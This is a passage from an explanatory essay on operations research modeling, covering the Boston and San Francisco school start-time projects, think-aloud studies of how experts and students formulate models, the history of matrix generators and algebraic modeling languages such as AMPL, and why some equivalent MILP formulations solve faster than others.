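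More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan. Ito, who then ran MIT's Media Lab and had cosigned an article criticizing the plan, later met the modelers and partly changed his mind. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls a photo they showed him in which nearly all the protesters were white, in a school system where about 15% of families are white. But the NAACP and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households would find it harder to rearrange their days. On 22 December the district withdrew the plan. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017) quotes the superintendent as writing that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". Boston kept the modelers' bus routes, which saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but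 gave up as much as $15 million more in savings.

The district held 17 community meetings and ran a survey that drew more than 10,000 responses. Respondents overwhelmingly wanted schools to start between 8 and 8:30, which was of little use when buses had to make several trips. Families told the district what they wanted without seeing what it would cost or how it would affect other schools. Ito thinks they would have accepted the plan on the whole if they had understood its goals. Goodman is less sure, and thinks it may have been unacceptable to too many families no matter how the district explained it.

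### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help with the same problem. A new California law required middle and high schools to start later by 2022. This time Delarue and Martin, working with Zhen Lian, narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules instead of looking for the best one. They used a much simpler approximation of bus costs, which cut the computing time per schedule to tens of seconds. They then built a Google spreadsheet in which officials could tick boxes for different requirements and see the best remaining options, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches.

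The district chose its schedule by April 2021 and introduced it that August. Delarue, Lian and Martin's *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports savings of more than $5 million a year, while the district had predicted about $3 million in its announcement. The paper calls this the first optimization-driven change of school start times in the United States.

A year later the district surveyed families and staff, but only at elementary and K-8 schools. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of nearly 28,000 people approved. *Surprise?*, a student poster by Patel (2023), analyzes 6,304 responses. The approval looks lukewarm there, with an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.09 among parents who got their first choice of start time, 2.73 among those who got their second, and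 1.84 among those who got their third. The 28,000 may be the number of people who received the survey. The response rate would then be about 23%, which fits the rates the poster gives for individual schools.

### Was it the framing?

*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), by Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, reuses the San Francisco problem for simulated conversations with language models. The three write that the Boston project failed because stakeholders felt excluded, whereas the San Francisco project let principals, parents and others explore the trade-offs. Martin worked on both projects, so he knows them well but isn't a neutral judge. The cities also differed in other ways, so exclusion may not be the only reason the Boston project failed.

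| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to change | The district's own goals | State law, plus the district's own goals |
| Schools with a new start time | 84% | 79 of 127 (62%) |
| Largest changes | 22 schools by two hours or more | 15 schools by an hour or more |
| Families' routines | In place | Already upset by the pandemic |
| Time to compute a schedule | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |

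The San Francisco counts, from the school district (SFUSD, 2021), show a much milder change, which may explain the calmer reaction better than the new tools do. Some of that mildness could result from better framing, because the tools showed officials how much disruption each option would cause. But 48 schools already started at one of the three times the district settled on, so it had less to change. The law also mattered, because it meant opponents could not simply demand that high schools stay as they were.

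It is also unclear how many parents, if any, used the tools. The paper's abstract and the Darden article both describe tools for policymakers, and only the later paper by Drossman and colleagues mentions parents. A district may not need such tools. Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later* describes three districts, including Saint Paul in Minnesota, that made similar changes and kept them. If San Francisco's change was the first in the country to be driven by optimization, the districts that changed earlier did so without it.

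Computing speed also mattered in San Francisco, because officials can't explore trade-offs in a meeting if every new idea takes half an hour. But the speed came mostly from the modelers' willingness to accept a cruder, "good enough" model of bus costs. Delarue and his coauthors also built a simple mathematical model of two teams with different expertise that depend on each other's progress. In that model, making the teams less dependent on each other helps more than making either one more productive, and the authors conclude that better interactive tools are a better investment than faster algorithms.

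The case for blaming the framing is much stronger if we consider only Boston. The algorithm worked as intended, but the district had dropped "minimizing overall change" from its goals, and two weeks after the vote it withdrew the plan because of the disruption. The modelers could have added limits on extreme changes, such as very early dismissals. Nobody knows whether a gentler schedule would have survived, because the district never tried one. Such a schedule would also have preserved more of the old unfairness, and might have satisfied only the families who benefited from it.

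A better-framed problem can still be hard to solve. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (2025) describes a project that took input from policymakers and the community, but its solver could not prove optimality for most instances. In later work on San Francisco's school zones, described in *Optimization Meets Participation*, stakeholders used interactive tools to choose constraints, and often no set of zones could satisfy them all. The stakeholders then had to decide which constraints to relax, and they did not necessarily agree.

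## How experts build a first model

Once a modeler and a client roughly agree on the problem, the modeler has to decide what to include in a first model. Operations researchers often call this an art. In the 1990s, Thomas Willemain of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tried to find out what the art consists of by recording experts as they thought aloud.

### Twelve experts thinking aloud

*Model Formulation* (Willemain, 1995) describes what twelve skilled analysts did in hour-long sessions on artificial but realistic problems. Four of them worked on all four problems and the other eight on one each, for a total of 24 sessions.

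Waisel, Wallace and Willemain, in *Using Diagrammatic Representations in Mathematical Modeling*, describe the experiment's four problems as ranging from simple and clear to complex and vague. The easiest was to decide how many draft commercials an advertiser should produce before airing the final one. The hardest was to decide how many trees the world should plant and harvest each year to reach an "ecologically prudent" number without drastic changes in production and consumption. The other two were about graduate admissions and alumni donations. Only the commercials problem explicitly required an optimum, so the experiment is about operations research in general more than about optimization.

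Willemain sorted the lines of the transcripts by what the expert was thinking about. The main topics were the problem's context, the model's structure, its realization (getting numbers into it and results out), its assessment, and its implementation by the client. About 60% of the lines were about structure, but the experts rarely stayed on it for long. They changed topic 1,451 times, which is about once a minute according to *Conceptual modelling and the project process in real simulation projects*, a later survey of modelers that reviews Willemain's data. In 37% of these changes, an expert went from building the model to criticizing it or back.

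One expert, working on admissions, first sketched a rule that scored applicants from 0 to 10 and admitted anyone with a 6 or more. The next sketch was a feedback loop that used students' later success to correct the rule, apparently because the expert remembered that the exercise also asked for a way to evaluate the system. The expert then tried another formulation, and ended with the idea that an applicant who meets all the criteria well enough should get in, even if someone else is better. By then both the form and the purpose of the model had changed, since a university that admits everyone above a standard doesn't need to rank applicants.

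Waisel and her coauthors had to infer the reasons for these revisions from the transcripts and sketches. They linked about 39% of the transcript lines to a sketch, ranging from 34% for the commercials problem to 45% for the trees problem. Wallace, Willemain and Waisel (2008) found that experts generally also began sketching sooner on harder problems.

### Imagining the later stages

Willemain concluded that experts carry out "thought experiments involving the other stages" while still formulating. At the depot company, an expert who had just written that A could serve all four customers might ask whether one driver could make both long trips in a shift. That question belongs to assessment, but asking it early would bring drivers' hours into the model before anyone had run a solver. The expert might also ask where the delivery costs would come from, and choose a simpler model if the company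 had no records. The modelers Lawless and colleagues interviewed described moving between stages in a similar way over whole projects.

This skill is partly independent of mathematics, and the experts thought so too. In *Insights on Modeling from a Dozen Experts*, Willemain (1994) asked the same twelve people about their work, and eleven listed the qualities of an effective modeler. Of their answers, 43% were about mind-set, including creativity, and 26% about nontechnical expertise such as communication and time management, which leaves at most 31% for technical skill and knowledge. But all twelve had plenty of technical skill, so they may have taken the mathematics for granted and named what separates a good modeler from an average one.

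### What beginners get wrong

Beginners do have trouble with the mathematics, even when a textbook has already defined the problem. In *Imposing Structure on Linear Programming Problems*, Orlikowski and Dhar (1986) asked two experts and three graduate students to formulate five textbook problems as linear programs, which they did not have to solve. The students had all passed at least one introductory course, but none of their fifteen formulations was correct.

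One problem was about an airline that buys jet fuel from three oil companies for four airports. The table shows the cost per gallon, including transport.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C | Gallons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport 1 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 110,000 |
| Airport 2 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 220,000 |
| Airport 3 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 330,000 |
| Airport 4 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 440,000 |
| Gallons available | 275,000 | 555,000 | 660,000 | |

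An expert recognized a "classic transportation problem", a standard type in which several suppliers serve several customers. Let $x_{ij}$ be the gallons that company $i$ delivers to airport $j$, $c_{ij}$ the cost per gallon, $s_i$ the fuel available and $d_j$ the fuel needed. The model is then

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_i \sum_j c_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} \le s_i, \qquad \sum_i x_{ij} \ge d_j, \qquad x_{ij} \ge 0.$$

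The two subscripts let the airline use the same model whether it serves four airports or four hundred.

One of the students wanted to start with airport 4, find fuel for it, and then move on to the next. This turns one decision into four. Suppose the airline goes through the airports from 4 to 1 and always buys from the cheapest company that has fuel left. Airport 4 then takes 440,000 gallons from company C, so airport 3 can get only 220,000 gallons at a cost of 4, and the airline has to pay 9 for the rest. The total cost is 3.9% above the optimum. Going from 1 to 4 instead brings it to within 0.6% of the optimum, but the method includes no rule for choosing the order.

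In another problem, an advertiser wants to reach several audiences at the lowest cost, and each medium has a score for how well it reaches each audience. A student called this "an advertising problem", added up the exposure levels and required the sum to be no more than the total money. An expert saw a blending problem, in which each medium is an ingredient that supplies exposure. The advertising problem has the same structure as Dantzig's diet problem, with media in place of foods and audiences in place of nutrients. The experts also checked that the units in their formulas matched, which would have caught the student's mistake of comparing exposure with money.

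Two experts and three students are far too few to estimate how common these mistakes are. But unlike Willemain's experiment, this one has a clear standard for whether a formulation is right. The problems were tidy enough to allow that, but recognizing a standard problem type helps less when nobody has decided what to minimize.

### How students differ from experts on vaguer problems

Steven Powell, who taught modeling at Dartmouth's business school, and Willemain repeated the thinking-aloud experiment with 28 MBA students on open-ended problems. In each of two sessions about ten weeks apart, every student worked on two problems for half an hour each, for a total of 112 exercises.

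Powell and Willemain saw five recurring faults. The students relied too much on whatever data they had, took shortcuts to an answer, made too little use of abstract variables and relationships, did not monitor their own progress well, and brainstormed instead of working through the problem in a structured way. Some did calculations on irrelevant numbers simply because the numbers were there. Powell and Willemain add in *Teaching Novices to Model* (OR/MS Today, 2006) that novices often settle on one approach too early and follow it uncritically, sometimes with bad results.

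*How novices formulate models. Part II* (Willemain and Powell, 2007) compared the students' transcripts with those of the twelve experts. The later survey calculated the switching times below from the two sets of counts. It left out remarks that fitted none of the main topics, so the experts' time is slightly longer than the one minute given earlier.

| | Experts | MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 28 |
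| Exercises | 24, of 60 minutes each | 112, of 30 minutes each |
| Average time before changing topic | 71 seconds | 203 seconds |
| Most common alternation | Structure and assessment | Structure and context |

The experts tended to propose part of a model and then look for what was wrong with it, while the students tended to propose something and then go back to the problem description. The students also spent a much larger share of their time on context.

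Some of this difference may come from the design of the experiment. The experts generally moved through the topics in the usual order over the hour, despite jumping around, so a session that ended after 30 minutes would contain proportionally more of the early work, when anyone is still figuring out what the problem is. The shorter sessions explain the slower switching less convincingly, since the gap is almost threefold. The experts also knew far more about modeling, so their switching may result from having more to criticize and more alternatives to consider, which students would not gain from being told to change topic every minute.

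### Does more switching mean better modeling?

If frequent switching made modelers good, the best professionals would presumably switch more often than the rest. The available test comes from simulation, a neighboring branch of operations research. A simulation model imitates how a system behaves over time, and its users try out different policies on it instead of using a solver to find the best one.

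In *Model development in discrete-event simulation and system dynamics*, Tako and Robinson (2010) recorded ten professionals who each had 60 to 90 minutes to build a model of the UK prison population. Five used discrete-event simulation, which follows individual people or objects through queues and activities. The other five used system dynamics, which treats them as stocks and flows. The two groups changed topic almost equally often, 505 and 507 times in total.

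*Exploring the model development process in discrete-event simulation*, a follow-up paper, added a sixth modeler to the recordings of the discrete-event modelers and found no clear relationship between experience and how often they switched topics. The modeler with the most experience, 13 years, changed topic from one thought to the next 46% of the time, the lowest rate of the six. The two with the least, four years each, had rates of 49% and 63%.

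A sample of six is too small to rule out a relationship, and years of work are a crude measure of skill. The follow-up paper did not try to evaluate how effective the modeling was, and Willemain's results cover what experts thought about but not how good their models were. So rapid switching distinguishes professionals from MBA students, but nobody has used these recordings to show that it leads to better models.

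The prison exercise also tested less of the formulation process than Willemain's problems did. Tako and Robinson gave everyone a simple diagram of how prisoners enter, leave and return, and some of the data. The six discrete-event modelers devoted 42% of their words to coding the model in software, 13% to designing it and only 1% to understanding the problem. They worked alone and had no client to question.

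Even so, the two groups approached the problem differently. The system dynamics modelers thought about goals beyond predicting the number of prisoners, such as reducing crime or the cost of prisons to society. The discrete-event modelers mostly kept to the diagram and suggested adding detail, such as where the prisons are. Each group had only five people, so the difference could be chance. People may also choose the technique that suits how they already think. But the difference fits Ackoff's complaint that analysts define problems to suit their techniques.

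### What happens to the first model

In the 2006 survey of simulation modelers, 102 respondents, half of whom worked at universities, answered questions about the last project they had completed. Most (80%) preferred to start with a small model and add to it.

Only 2 of 101 respondents said they had developed one design and left it unchanged. The share was somewhat higher when respondents answered a more detailed question about changes at each stage, where they reported no changes in 8 of 88 projects. The final model was more complex than the first design in two thirds of the projects and simpler in about a fifth.

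| Stage | Average share of project time | Projects in which the design changed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 11% | not asked |
| Designing the model | 12% | not asked |
| Collecting and analyzing data | 16% | 66% |
| Writing the code | 27% | 69% |
| Checking the model | 13% | 54% |
| Running experiments | 13% | 44% |
| Reporting results | 8% | not asked |

The most common reason for changing a model was better information about the real system, at 45% of the reasons given. Another 25% of the reasons were that the model was unrealistic, 18% that the client required something else, and 13% that the problem itself had changed. An expert thinking alone might have noticed that the model was unrealistic and could have guessed that some information was missing, but would still have had to get that information from someone. Yet in 31% of the projects the modeler had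 not talked to management to understand the problem, and in nearly half the modeler had not observed the system directly.

Planning ahead seems to have helped somewhat. Among modelers who finished the design before they began coding, 20% later changed it significantly, compared with 44% of those who were still designing while they coded. Familiarity with the problem could also explain this difference, because it makes the design easier to finish early and leaves less to discover later.

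Understanding the problem and designing the model together took 23% of the time, less than coding alone, so the time shares don't support calling formulation the bottleneck on the basis of hours. The respondents often named data collection and analysis as the hardest task. However, time spent redesigning a model during coding or checking was probably recorded as coding or checking, and a short conversation about what to include can determine months of later work. Software has also changed a great deal since 2006.

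All the respondents had finished their projects, and 93% considered them at least somewhat successful, so the survey probably underrepresents failures. How far the results carry over to optimization is also uncertain. A simulation modeler who leaves something out may still get a fair picture of how the current system behaves. A solver searches for the best plan the model allows, so it often finds the plan that benefits most from the omission, as with the steel mill's negative tons of coils. If anything, starting small and adding detail later requires more self-criticism in optimization than in simulation.

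### Can people learn this?

Experience appears to matter, since 71% of the survey's respondents had drawn on a similar earlier problem when designing their model. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference on any question between people with up to three years of experience and those with more. The less experienced group had only 28 members, all already working in simulation, and some may have had senior colleagues helping them.

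Powell and Willemain tried to measure the effect of teaching directly. Between the two sessions of their experiment, four of the 28 students took Powell's course on the art of modeling. Their behavior shifted slightly more toward that of the experts than the other students' behavior did. The abstract of the 2007 paper reports "indications that the course helped", but the column in OR/MS Today describes the statistical evidence as weak and states that the evaluation failed to show dramatic improvements. Powell was also testing his own course, and students who act more like experts do not necessarily produce better models.

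The evidence that students can learn to recognize standard structures is somewhat better. *Using Analogical Reasoning and Schema Formation* compared ways of teaching people to formulate linear programs. Students did better on later problems if they learned a conceptual framework before seeing the examples than if they learned it afterward or not at all. This agrees with Orlikowski and Dhar's advice to teach the standard problem types explicitly, so that a student facing the jet fuel problem would look for suppliers and customers before trying to find fuel for airport 4.

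## Writing the model in a language that any solver can read

The expert's three-line model of the jet fuel problem works for any number of airports, but a solver needs the actual numbers. Four airports require 12 costs, 24 constraint coefficients and 7 limits, while four hundred require 1,200 costs, 2,400 coefficients and 403 limits. Producing this list is called encoding, and through much of the 1970s people did it by writing a separate computer program for each model.

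### Punched cards and matrix generators

In the 1960s IBM designed a file format for its linear programming system, MPS/360, and other solvers adopted it. Debian's *glpk08.tex*, a chapter from the manual of an open-source solver, describes the layout. The file was a deck of 80-column punched cards. On each card the first name had to sit in columns 5 to 12 and the first number in columns 25 to 36, and names could have at most eight characters. The deck went through the variables one at a time and listed the nonzero coefficients of each. These are the cards for two of the ten variables in the depot model, the decision to open A and the share of customer 1's delivery that comes from A:

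```
    OPENA     COST         100.00000   LINK1A        -1.00000
              LINK2A        -1.00000   LINK3A        -1.00000
              LINK4A        -1.00000
    S1A       COST          10.00000   SERVE1         1.00000
              LINK1A         1.00000
```

OPENA adds 100 to the cost and has a coefficient of −1 in the four constraints that stop a closed depot from making deliveries. Cards elsewhere in the deck restrict it to 0 or 1. The format cannot specify whether to minimize or maximize, and the default is to minimize. A programmer who copied in the steel mill's profits without reversing their signs would therefore get a plan to produce nothing.

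Even a modest model had too many coefficients to type in reliably, so modelers wrote programs called matrix generators, often in Fortran, that computed the coefficients from a few tables of data. Fourer (2012), in *On the Evolution of Optimization Modeling Systems*, quotes Martin Beale, who boasted in 1967 of having written one before breakfast on a Sunday, though it contained one mistake.

Finding such mistakes was the hard part. Analysts on a project at the US Federal Energy Administration began with a "laugh test", which a solution passed if it broke no constraints and had no outrageous values. If it failed, they paged through printouts of the solution and often the matrix, which together could be six inches thick. The information they needed fit on a page, but they had to know where to look. The project eventually developed software to do some of this searching.

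By the end of the 1970s, the developers of one commercial system complained that managing data, building models and reporting results cost far more than optimizing. They wrote that a computer could fairly cheaply optimize anything people could formulate and understand. This was long before most of the speed-ups that Bixby measured. The claim was probably true of the models people were running then, but the developers also noted that larger models became unmanageable, so modelers rarely found out what the solvers couldn't do.

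### Fourer's case for a translator

Robert Fourer worked on linear programming software in the 1970s and later helped design AMPL. His 1983 paper "Modeling Languages versus Matrix Generators for Linear Programming" starts from the fact that people and algorithms need different forms of the same model. He later explained in *Algebraic Modeling Languages for Optimization* that modelers write a short symbolic statement, which covers many cases and which their colleagues can read, whereas a solver needs every number for one particular case, in a long list arranged for fast computation.

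With a matrix generator, a person writes a new translation program for each model and debugs it by reading output that was never meant for people. Fourer proposed that the computer read the modeler's algebra directly. One translator could then serve every model, and its developers would have to debug it only once.

It seemed less obvious to others than to Fourer that a linear programming system should read algebra. An earlier working paper had simply asserted it, and the reviewers wanted a thorough justification. The 1983 paper gave one and cited 13 existing modeling languages, seven of which could express sums and constraints over whole sets. Fourer remembers that one referee opposed the first version and the other opposed only the revision, so a sympathetic editor was able to recommend the paper.

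### The depot model in AMPL

Fourer, David Gay and Brian Kernighan started AMPL at Bell Laboratories in the mid-1980s. The depot model looks like this in AMPL:

```
set DEPOT;
set CUST;

param open_cost {DEPOT} >= 0;
param delivery_cost {CUST, DEPOT} >= 0;

var Open {DEPOT} binary;
var Share {CUST, DEPOT} >= 0;

minimize Total_Cost:
    sum {j in DEPOT} open_cost[j] * Open[j]
  + sum {i in CUST, j in DEPOT} delivery_cost[i,j] * Share[i,j];

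subject to Serve {i in CUST}:
    sum {j in DEPOT} Share[i,j] = 1;

subject to Only_If_Open {i in CUST, j in DEPOT}:
    Share[i,j] <= Open[j];
```

The model first declares two sets, without listing their members. It then indexes each parameter and variable over one or both sets, so `delivery_cost {CUST, DEPOT}` represents one cost for each customer-depot pair. The objective and constraints are almost a transcription of the algebra, with `sum` in place of $\sum$. The single `Serve` statement produces a constraint for each customer. The `>= 0` after `Share` is needed because AMPL otherwise allows a variable to be negative. The MPS format makes variables nonnegative by default, which would have ruled out the steel mill's minus 1,400 tons of coils.

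The numbers go into a second file:

```
set DEPOT := A B;
set CUST := 1 2 3 4;

param open_cost := A 100  B 100;
param delivery_cost:  A   B :=
                  1   10  40
                  2   10  40
                  3   40  10
                  4   40  10 ;
```

The translator reads both files and combines them into an instance. Fourer, Gay and Kernighan (1990), in *AMPL*, describe how it does this. It parses the model, reads the data and checks them against the conditions in the model, so it would reject a delivery cost of −10 or a cost for a depot that isn't in the set. It then works out every coefficient, merges repeated terms and moves all the variables to the left-hand side. An optional step simplifies the result, for example by removing variables that can take only one value. Before that step, the part of the instance that concerns customer 1 is:

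| | Open[A] | Open[B] | Share[1,A] | Share[1,B] | | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total_Cost | 100 | 100 | 10 | 40 | minimize | |
| Serve[1] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | = | 1 |
| Only_If_Open[1,A] | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ≤ | 0 |
| Only_If_Open[1,B] | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | ≤ | 0 |

This instance has 10 variables, 12 constraints and 24 nonzero constraint coefficients. With fifty sites and a thousand customers, it would have 50,050 variables and 51,000 constraints, but the model file would not change.

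A few commands solve it and show the result:

```
model depots.mod;
data depots.dat;
option solver gurobi;
solve;
display Open;
display {j in DEPOT} sum {i in CUST} Share[i,j];
```

To try another solver, the modeler changes one word in the third line. Fourer ran a small transportation model with both CPLEX and Gurobi this way and got the same minimum cost from each. On the depot model, two solvers would both return a cost of 200, but one might open A and the other B, because both plans cost the same.

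The last command counts the deliveries from each depot, using the same algebraic notation as the model. The 1990 version of AMPL still sent the solver an MPS file with arbitrary eight-character names, but it kept a list of the modeler's names so that the solution could be reported with them.

### GAMS and the newer languages

GAMS, the General Algebraic Modeling System, is older than AMPL. Its creator, Alexander Meeraus, was an engineer who joined the World Bank in 1972 and worked on large economic planning models (INFORMS's *Alexander Meeraus*). He and Johannes Bisschop argued that planners keep changing their models because they use them to make sense of complicated situations. A model written in algebra also serves as its own documentation for anyone who knows basic algebra. GAMS became a commercial product in 1987, when Meeraus and two others founded a company. In a workshop presentation,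 GAMS (2015) reported that the system could call more than 30 solvers, and cited a critic who found it dated and unfriendly.

In GAMS, a single statement can declare a table of costs and fill in the numbers, which saves space. AMPL requires a separate data specification, which Fourer and colleagues thought would help prevent accidental changes to the model when only the data should change. Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) chose AMPL to test language models in *NLData2Opt*, partly because large companies also tend to store their data separately.

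*ExaModels.jl* (2026) recounts that the field has since moved toward libraries inside general programming languages, such as JuMP in Julia and Pyomo in Python. The model becomes part of an ordinary program, which can fetch delivery costs from a database, solve the model and send the plan to the depots. Pyomo can also export models in AMPL's file format. Fourer objects that these libraries express models less naturally and that modelers again have to separate programming bugs from modeling errors, which was the original trouble with matrix generators. He helped create a competing product, but the objection seems fair. Yet Another Math Programming Consultant's *Modeling languages vs Matrix Generators* (2015) describes a partial comeback of the matrix style among people who work in R and Matlab.

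CVXPY, another Python library, is meant for convex problems, in which a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. Convexity matters most for nonlinear models, where a solver might otherwise stop at a solution that is better only than those close to it. CVXPY checks each model using a list of basic functions with known curvature and a set of rules for combining them. Apart from whole-number requirements, it accepts only models that these rules can certify as convex.

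The rules are stricter than necessary. The function $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is convex, but CVXPY rejects it in this form because the rules do not cover the square root of a convex function. It accepts the same quantity written as the length of the vector $(1, x)$. The modeler therefore has to learn some convex analysis, but any problem that follows the rules is guaranteed to be convex. According to *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026), which extends CVXPY's approach to nonconvex problems, other modeling languages largely treat the formulation as a black box and may pass a badly structured one straight to the solver.

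### How much did the languages help?

There is little direct evidence on how much of people's time these languages save. When Fourer and colleagues timed AMPL, it took nearly nine minutes to translate a cash-management model with 24,277 variables into an instance for the solver, which then ran for more than ten hours. On a production-planning model, translation took 38 seconds and solving took about half as long. They concluded that using AMPL would seldom more than double the computer time, and that it would probably cost less overall because it saved people's time, which they hadn't measured.

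In *LP modeling languages for personal computers* (1993), Steiger and Sharda compared seven languages and wrote that all of them were substantially faster and more convenient to use than matrix generators. Their summary doesn't quantify the improvement, and the comparisons it lists are among the seven languages, not with matrix generators.

Dombrovskaia and Guzmán knew of no published tests of modeling languages on users, so for *Student's Approach to Linear Programming Modeling* they observed 56 computer science students working in AMPL. The students had four training sessions and then tried to model five textbook problems, one per session, without feedback. Half got a solution to the first problem, and between 21% and 34% got one to each of the others. All the students made syntax errors, and some never got a model to run. They also had trouble deciding what the constraints should be, so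 AMPL caused only part of their difficulty. Since nobody in the study used a matrix generator or any other language, we can't tell whether AMPL helped or hurt.

The indirect evidence is better. The accounts of six-inch printouts describe work that modelers no longer have to do. By 2012, four small companies had each spent two decades or more developing a general-purpose modeling language, so customers evidently found the languages worth paying for. It seems safe to conclude that the languages removed much tedious encoding, though nobody can say how many hours that saved.

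Modeling languages deserve less credit for competition between solvers, because the MPS format already let modelers give the same instance to different solvers. Gurobi's *MPS format* still describes it as the most widely used format for storing models. The languages did make switching easier, especially for nonlinear models, which otherwise require the modeler to write and debug a program for each nonlinear expression and its derivatives.

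Readability is useful, but it can be deceptive. *DSL or Code?* (Ayoughi, Dewar and colleagues, 2026) prints a production-planning model in both AMPL and Python code for Gurobi, for a company that wants high revenue and low storage costs. Gurobi can only maximize every goal or minimize every goal, so the Python version gives storage costs a negative weight, which is harder to read than AMPL's one line for each goal. But the Python version also gives revenue priority over storage costs, while the AMPL version doesn't rank them, so the more readable model leaves out a decision that somebody at the company has to make.

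Modelers also still do some translation by hand. Suppose a shipper will use a route only if at least $d$ tons travel on it. In Fourer's transportation model, expressing this takes an extra variable $z$, which is 1 if the shipper uses the route and 0 if not. With $x$ for the tons shipped and $M$ for the most that could ever be shipped, the constraint is

$$d\,z \le x \le M\,z.$$

This forces $x$ to be 0 if $z = 0$ and at least $d$ if $z = 1$. Some languages now accept words such as "or" and "not" and do part of this conversion automatically. But Fourer wrote in 2012 that replies to users that began with "First define some additional zero-one variables" were still "all too common".

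### A wrong model runs just as well

A translator can check a model's grammar and compare the data with the conditions the modeler wrote down, but it has no information about the company. If the modeler forgets the `Only_If_Open` constraint, AMPL translates the rest without a warning, and the solver reports a total cost of 40 with no depot open, which a person would recognize as absurd.

Other mistakes would pass this check. Suppose someone swaps customer 3's two delivery costs in the data file. Opening only A then appears to cost 170 and opening only B 230, so A looks clearly better even though the two actually tie. The data contain no negative or missing numbers, and the plan looks sensible.

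The languages do make a known omission cheap to repair. If the transport manager mentions that drivers' hours are limited, the modeler can add three statements and a table of hours:

```
param hours {CUST, DEPOT} >= 0;
param max_hours {DEPOT} >= 0;
subject to Shift {j in DEPOT}:
    sum {i in CUST} hours[i,j] * Share[i,j] <= max_hours[j];
```

Fourer argues that quick revisions like this keep clients involved and make them more likely to adopt the model. If so, automating the encoding also helps with framing, because a client who sees a new plan the same day may remember another rule missing from the model.

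These statements also introduce an error. Allowing fractional shares was safe only because the nearest open depot was always the cheapest choice, and a limit on hours can make that depot unavailable. If both depots have to open and B's drivers lack the time for two deliveries, the solver may send 60% of customer 3's single delivery from B and the rest from A. Declaring `Share` as `binary` would prevent this, but AMPL gives no warning, so the modeler has to notice the problem.

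## Choosing between formulations that mean the same

The depot model has eight constraints to stop closed depots from making deliveries, one for each customer and depot. A modeler who wanted a shorter model could write one per depot instead. No depot can serve more than four customers, so the constraint

$$\sum_i y_{ij} \le 4x_j$$

also rules out deliveries from a closed depot and puts no limit on an open one. This summed form allows the same plans as the original per-customer form, and the best of them still costs 200. With fifty sites and a thousand customers, the summed form needs 50 of these constraints and the per-customer form needs 50,000.

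The shorter model can still take far longer to solve, because the two forms differ once the solver drops the whole-number requirement. In the summed form, a depot then has to open only a quarter of the way for each customer it serves, so each delivery adds 25 to the opening costs, whichever depot it comes from. A near delivery costs 10 + 25 = 35, so the relaxed solution serves all four customers from nearby depots for 140, with each depot half open.

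In the per-customer form, customer 1's two shares must add up to 1, and neither can exceed the opening of its depot, so $x_A + x_B \ge 1$. Customers 1 and 2 can each get at most a share $x_A$ from nearby, so each costs at least $40 - 30x_A$ to serve. Customers 3 and 4 cost at least $40 - 30x_B$ each. The total is therefore at least

$$100(x_A + x_B) + 2(40 - 30x_A) + 2(40 - 30x_B) = 160 + 40(x_A + x_B) \ge 200.$$

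The relaxation can still half-open both depots, but half of every delivery then comes from far away and the total is 200.

Suppose the solver has already found the plan with A alone. In the per-customer form, the bound of 200 proves that no plan is cheaper. In the summed form, the bound of 140 does not rule out a cheaper plan, so the solver has to branch. With A closed, the relaxation costs 200. With A open, it costs 190 and leaves B half open, so the solver branches again and gets 200 with B closed and 240 with B open. The summed form therefore requires five linear programs for a proof that takes one in the per-customer form.

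The difference grows quickly with the size of the problem. Suppose the company faces the same decision in several separate towns and puts them all in one model. Each town has two equally good plans, so ten towns have $2^{10}$ best combinations. In the summed form, the solver can discard a branch containing a best combination only after it has closed a depot in every town, and by then the branch contains no other best combination. Plain branch and bound therefore ends up with at least 1,024 branches for ten towns and over a million for twenty. The per-customer form still needs only one relaxation, as long as the solver finds a best whole-number plan. A modern solver might detect that the towns are independent, but real models rarely divide into fully independent parts.

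### What "strong" means

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of a model's feasible solutions is the smallest convex set that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. If the relaxation of a MILP is exactly this hull, every corner meets the whole-number requirement. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it would find the best solution without branching.

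One formulation is stronger than another if the solutions its relaxation allows are a proper subset of those the other's relaxation allows. When the formulations have different extra variables, the comparison covers only the variables they share. Adding up a depot's four per-customer constraints gives the summed constraint, so the summed form allows every solution that the per-customer form allows. The plan with half-open depots and only near deliveries satisfies only the summed form, so the per-customer form is stronger. Modelers also loosely call a formulation strong when its relaxation is close to the hull.

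The per-customer form describes the hull exactly with two depots, but it may not with three. Suppose there are three depots and three customers, each customer is near two depots, each depot is near two customers, and a far delivery costs 200. The best plan opens two depots and costs 230 in total. The relaxation half-opens all three and splits each customer's delivery between the two nearby depots, for a total of 180. More constraints could close this gap, but for large, hard problems a complete description of the hull is usually far too long to write down.

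### Either-or conditions

The 4 in the summed constraint is what modelers call a "big M", a number large enough to switch a constraint off. If a modeler wrote 1,000 instead, the optimal plan would not change, but the relaxation could serve two customers from a depot that is only 0.002 open, and the bound would fall from 140 to 40.4. A million would be worse, because solvers tolerate small rounding errors and might treat an opening of 0.000002 as zero, then report deliveries from a closed depot.

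Big M's are most common in either-or conditions. Suppose a machine is available for ten hours and has to do two three-hour jobs, in either order. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be their start times, both between 0 and 7, and let $z$ be 1 if job 1 goes first and 0 if job 2 does:

$$s_1 + 3 \le s_2 + M(1-z), \qquad s_2 + 3 \le s_1 + Mz.$$

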